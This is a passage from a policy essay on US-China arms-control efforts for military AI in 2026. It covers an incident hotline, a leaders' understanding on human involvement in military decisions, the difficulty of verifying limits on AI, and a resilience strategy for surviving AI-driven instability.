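In September 2026, the United States and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on "super intelligence" and to open a channel for incidents involving it, according to Mint's *US-China set up SI Dialogue to discuss AI incidents*. The Los Angeles Times traced the renewed interest to alarm in both capitals over the hacking abilities of Anthropic's Mythos model. The channel could help most when a government doesn't know what has happened. If a Chinese data centre failed during a crisis, Chinese officials could use the channel to ask whether the United States was responsible before they retaliated.

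The Cold War hotline is an encouraging precedent. Washington and Moscow set it up in 1963, after the Cuban Missile Crisis, and the United States used it during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973 to prevent miscalculation. But a hotline is too slow for an exchange that lasts seconds, and the other side may not believe the answer. War on the Rocks adds that states can easily abandon such arrangements. In 2023, for example, Russia stopped sharing information about its forces under a European agreement.

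#### Limits on delegation

In November 2026, Trump and Xi reached an understanding on military AI more generally. U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said they had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without a person involved, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. China's state news agency was vaguer, saying Xi had called for the two countries to ensure that AI "remains under human control" (Rediff, *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

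TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained what counts as a major operation or how anyone would monitor compliance. Under Bessent's wording, even Lacey's war scenario might comply, because people decide to start the war and machines then run it. A targeting cell in which an officer approves each strike after a 20-second glance would also comply. A more useful limit would specify which decisions need a person, such as attacking nuclear command systems or widening a war to another region, and how long that person must have to decide.

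### What could be verified

Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe explain in Kreps and colleagues' collection why limits on military AI are hard to check. The same software can manage deliveries or direct drones, and both armies and companies use it widely. An inspector who looked closely enough to tell which use it served would also learn military and commercial secrets. Nuclear technology was easier to control because fewer people used it and it needed special facilities.

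Inspectors could count drone launchers, measure how much electricity a data centre uses and examine its chips. But they could not easily confirm that a swarm waits for human approval, because its owner could show them one version of the software and install another later.

Vaynman and Volpe propose making military AI easier to recognize instead of limiting AI as a whole. Leading states and companies would form a "cartel" and agree that military systems must have distinctive hardware, digital markers or safety procedures. Companies might join to gain government contracts or to keep access to large markets. The scheme would reduce honest mistakes about which systems are military, but it would do less against the kind of government that rivals fear most, one that secretly leaves the markers off.

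Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, argue that the United States should prepare to survive whatever course AI takes, without trying to win the race or slow it down. Without needing an agreement with its rivals, a government could make its nuclear forces harder to find, spread out its data centres and keep backup communications. Most of these measures threaten nobody, so a rival has little reason to respond with an arms build-up. However, they cost money and reduce efficiency, and Mueller expects the private companies that own much of America's AI industry to resist unless the government can convince them of the danger.
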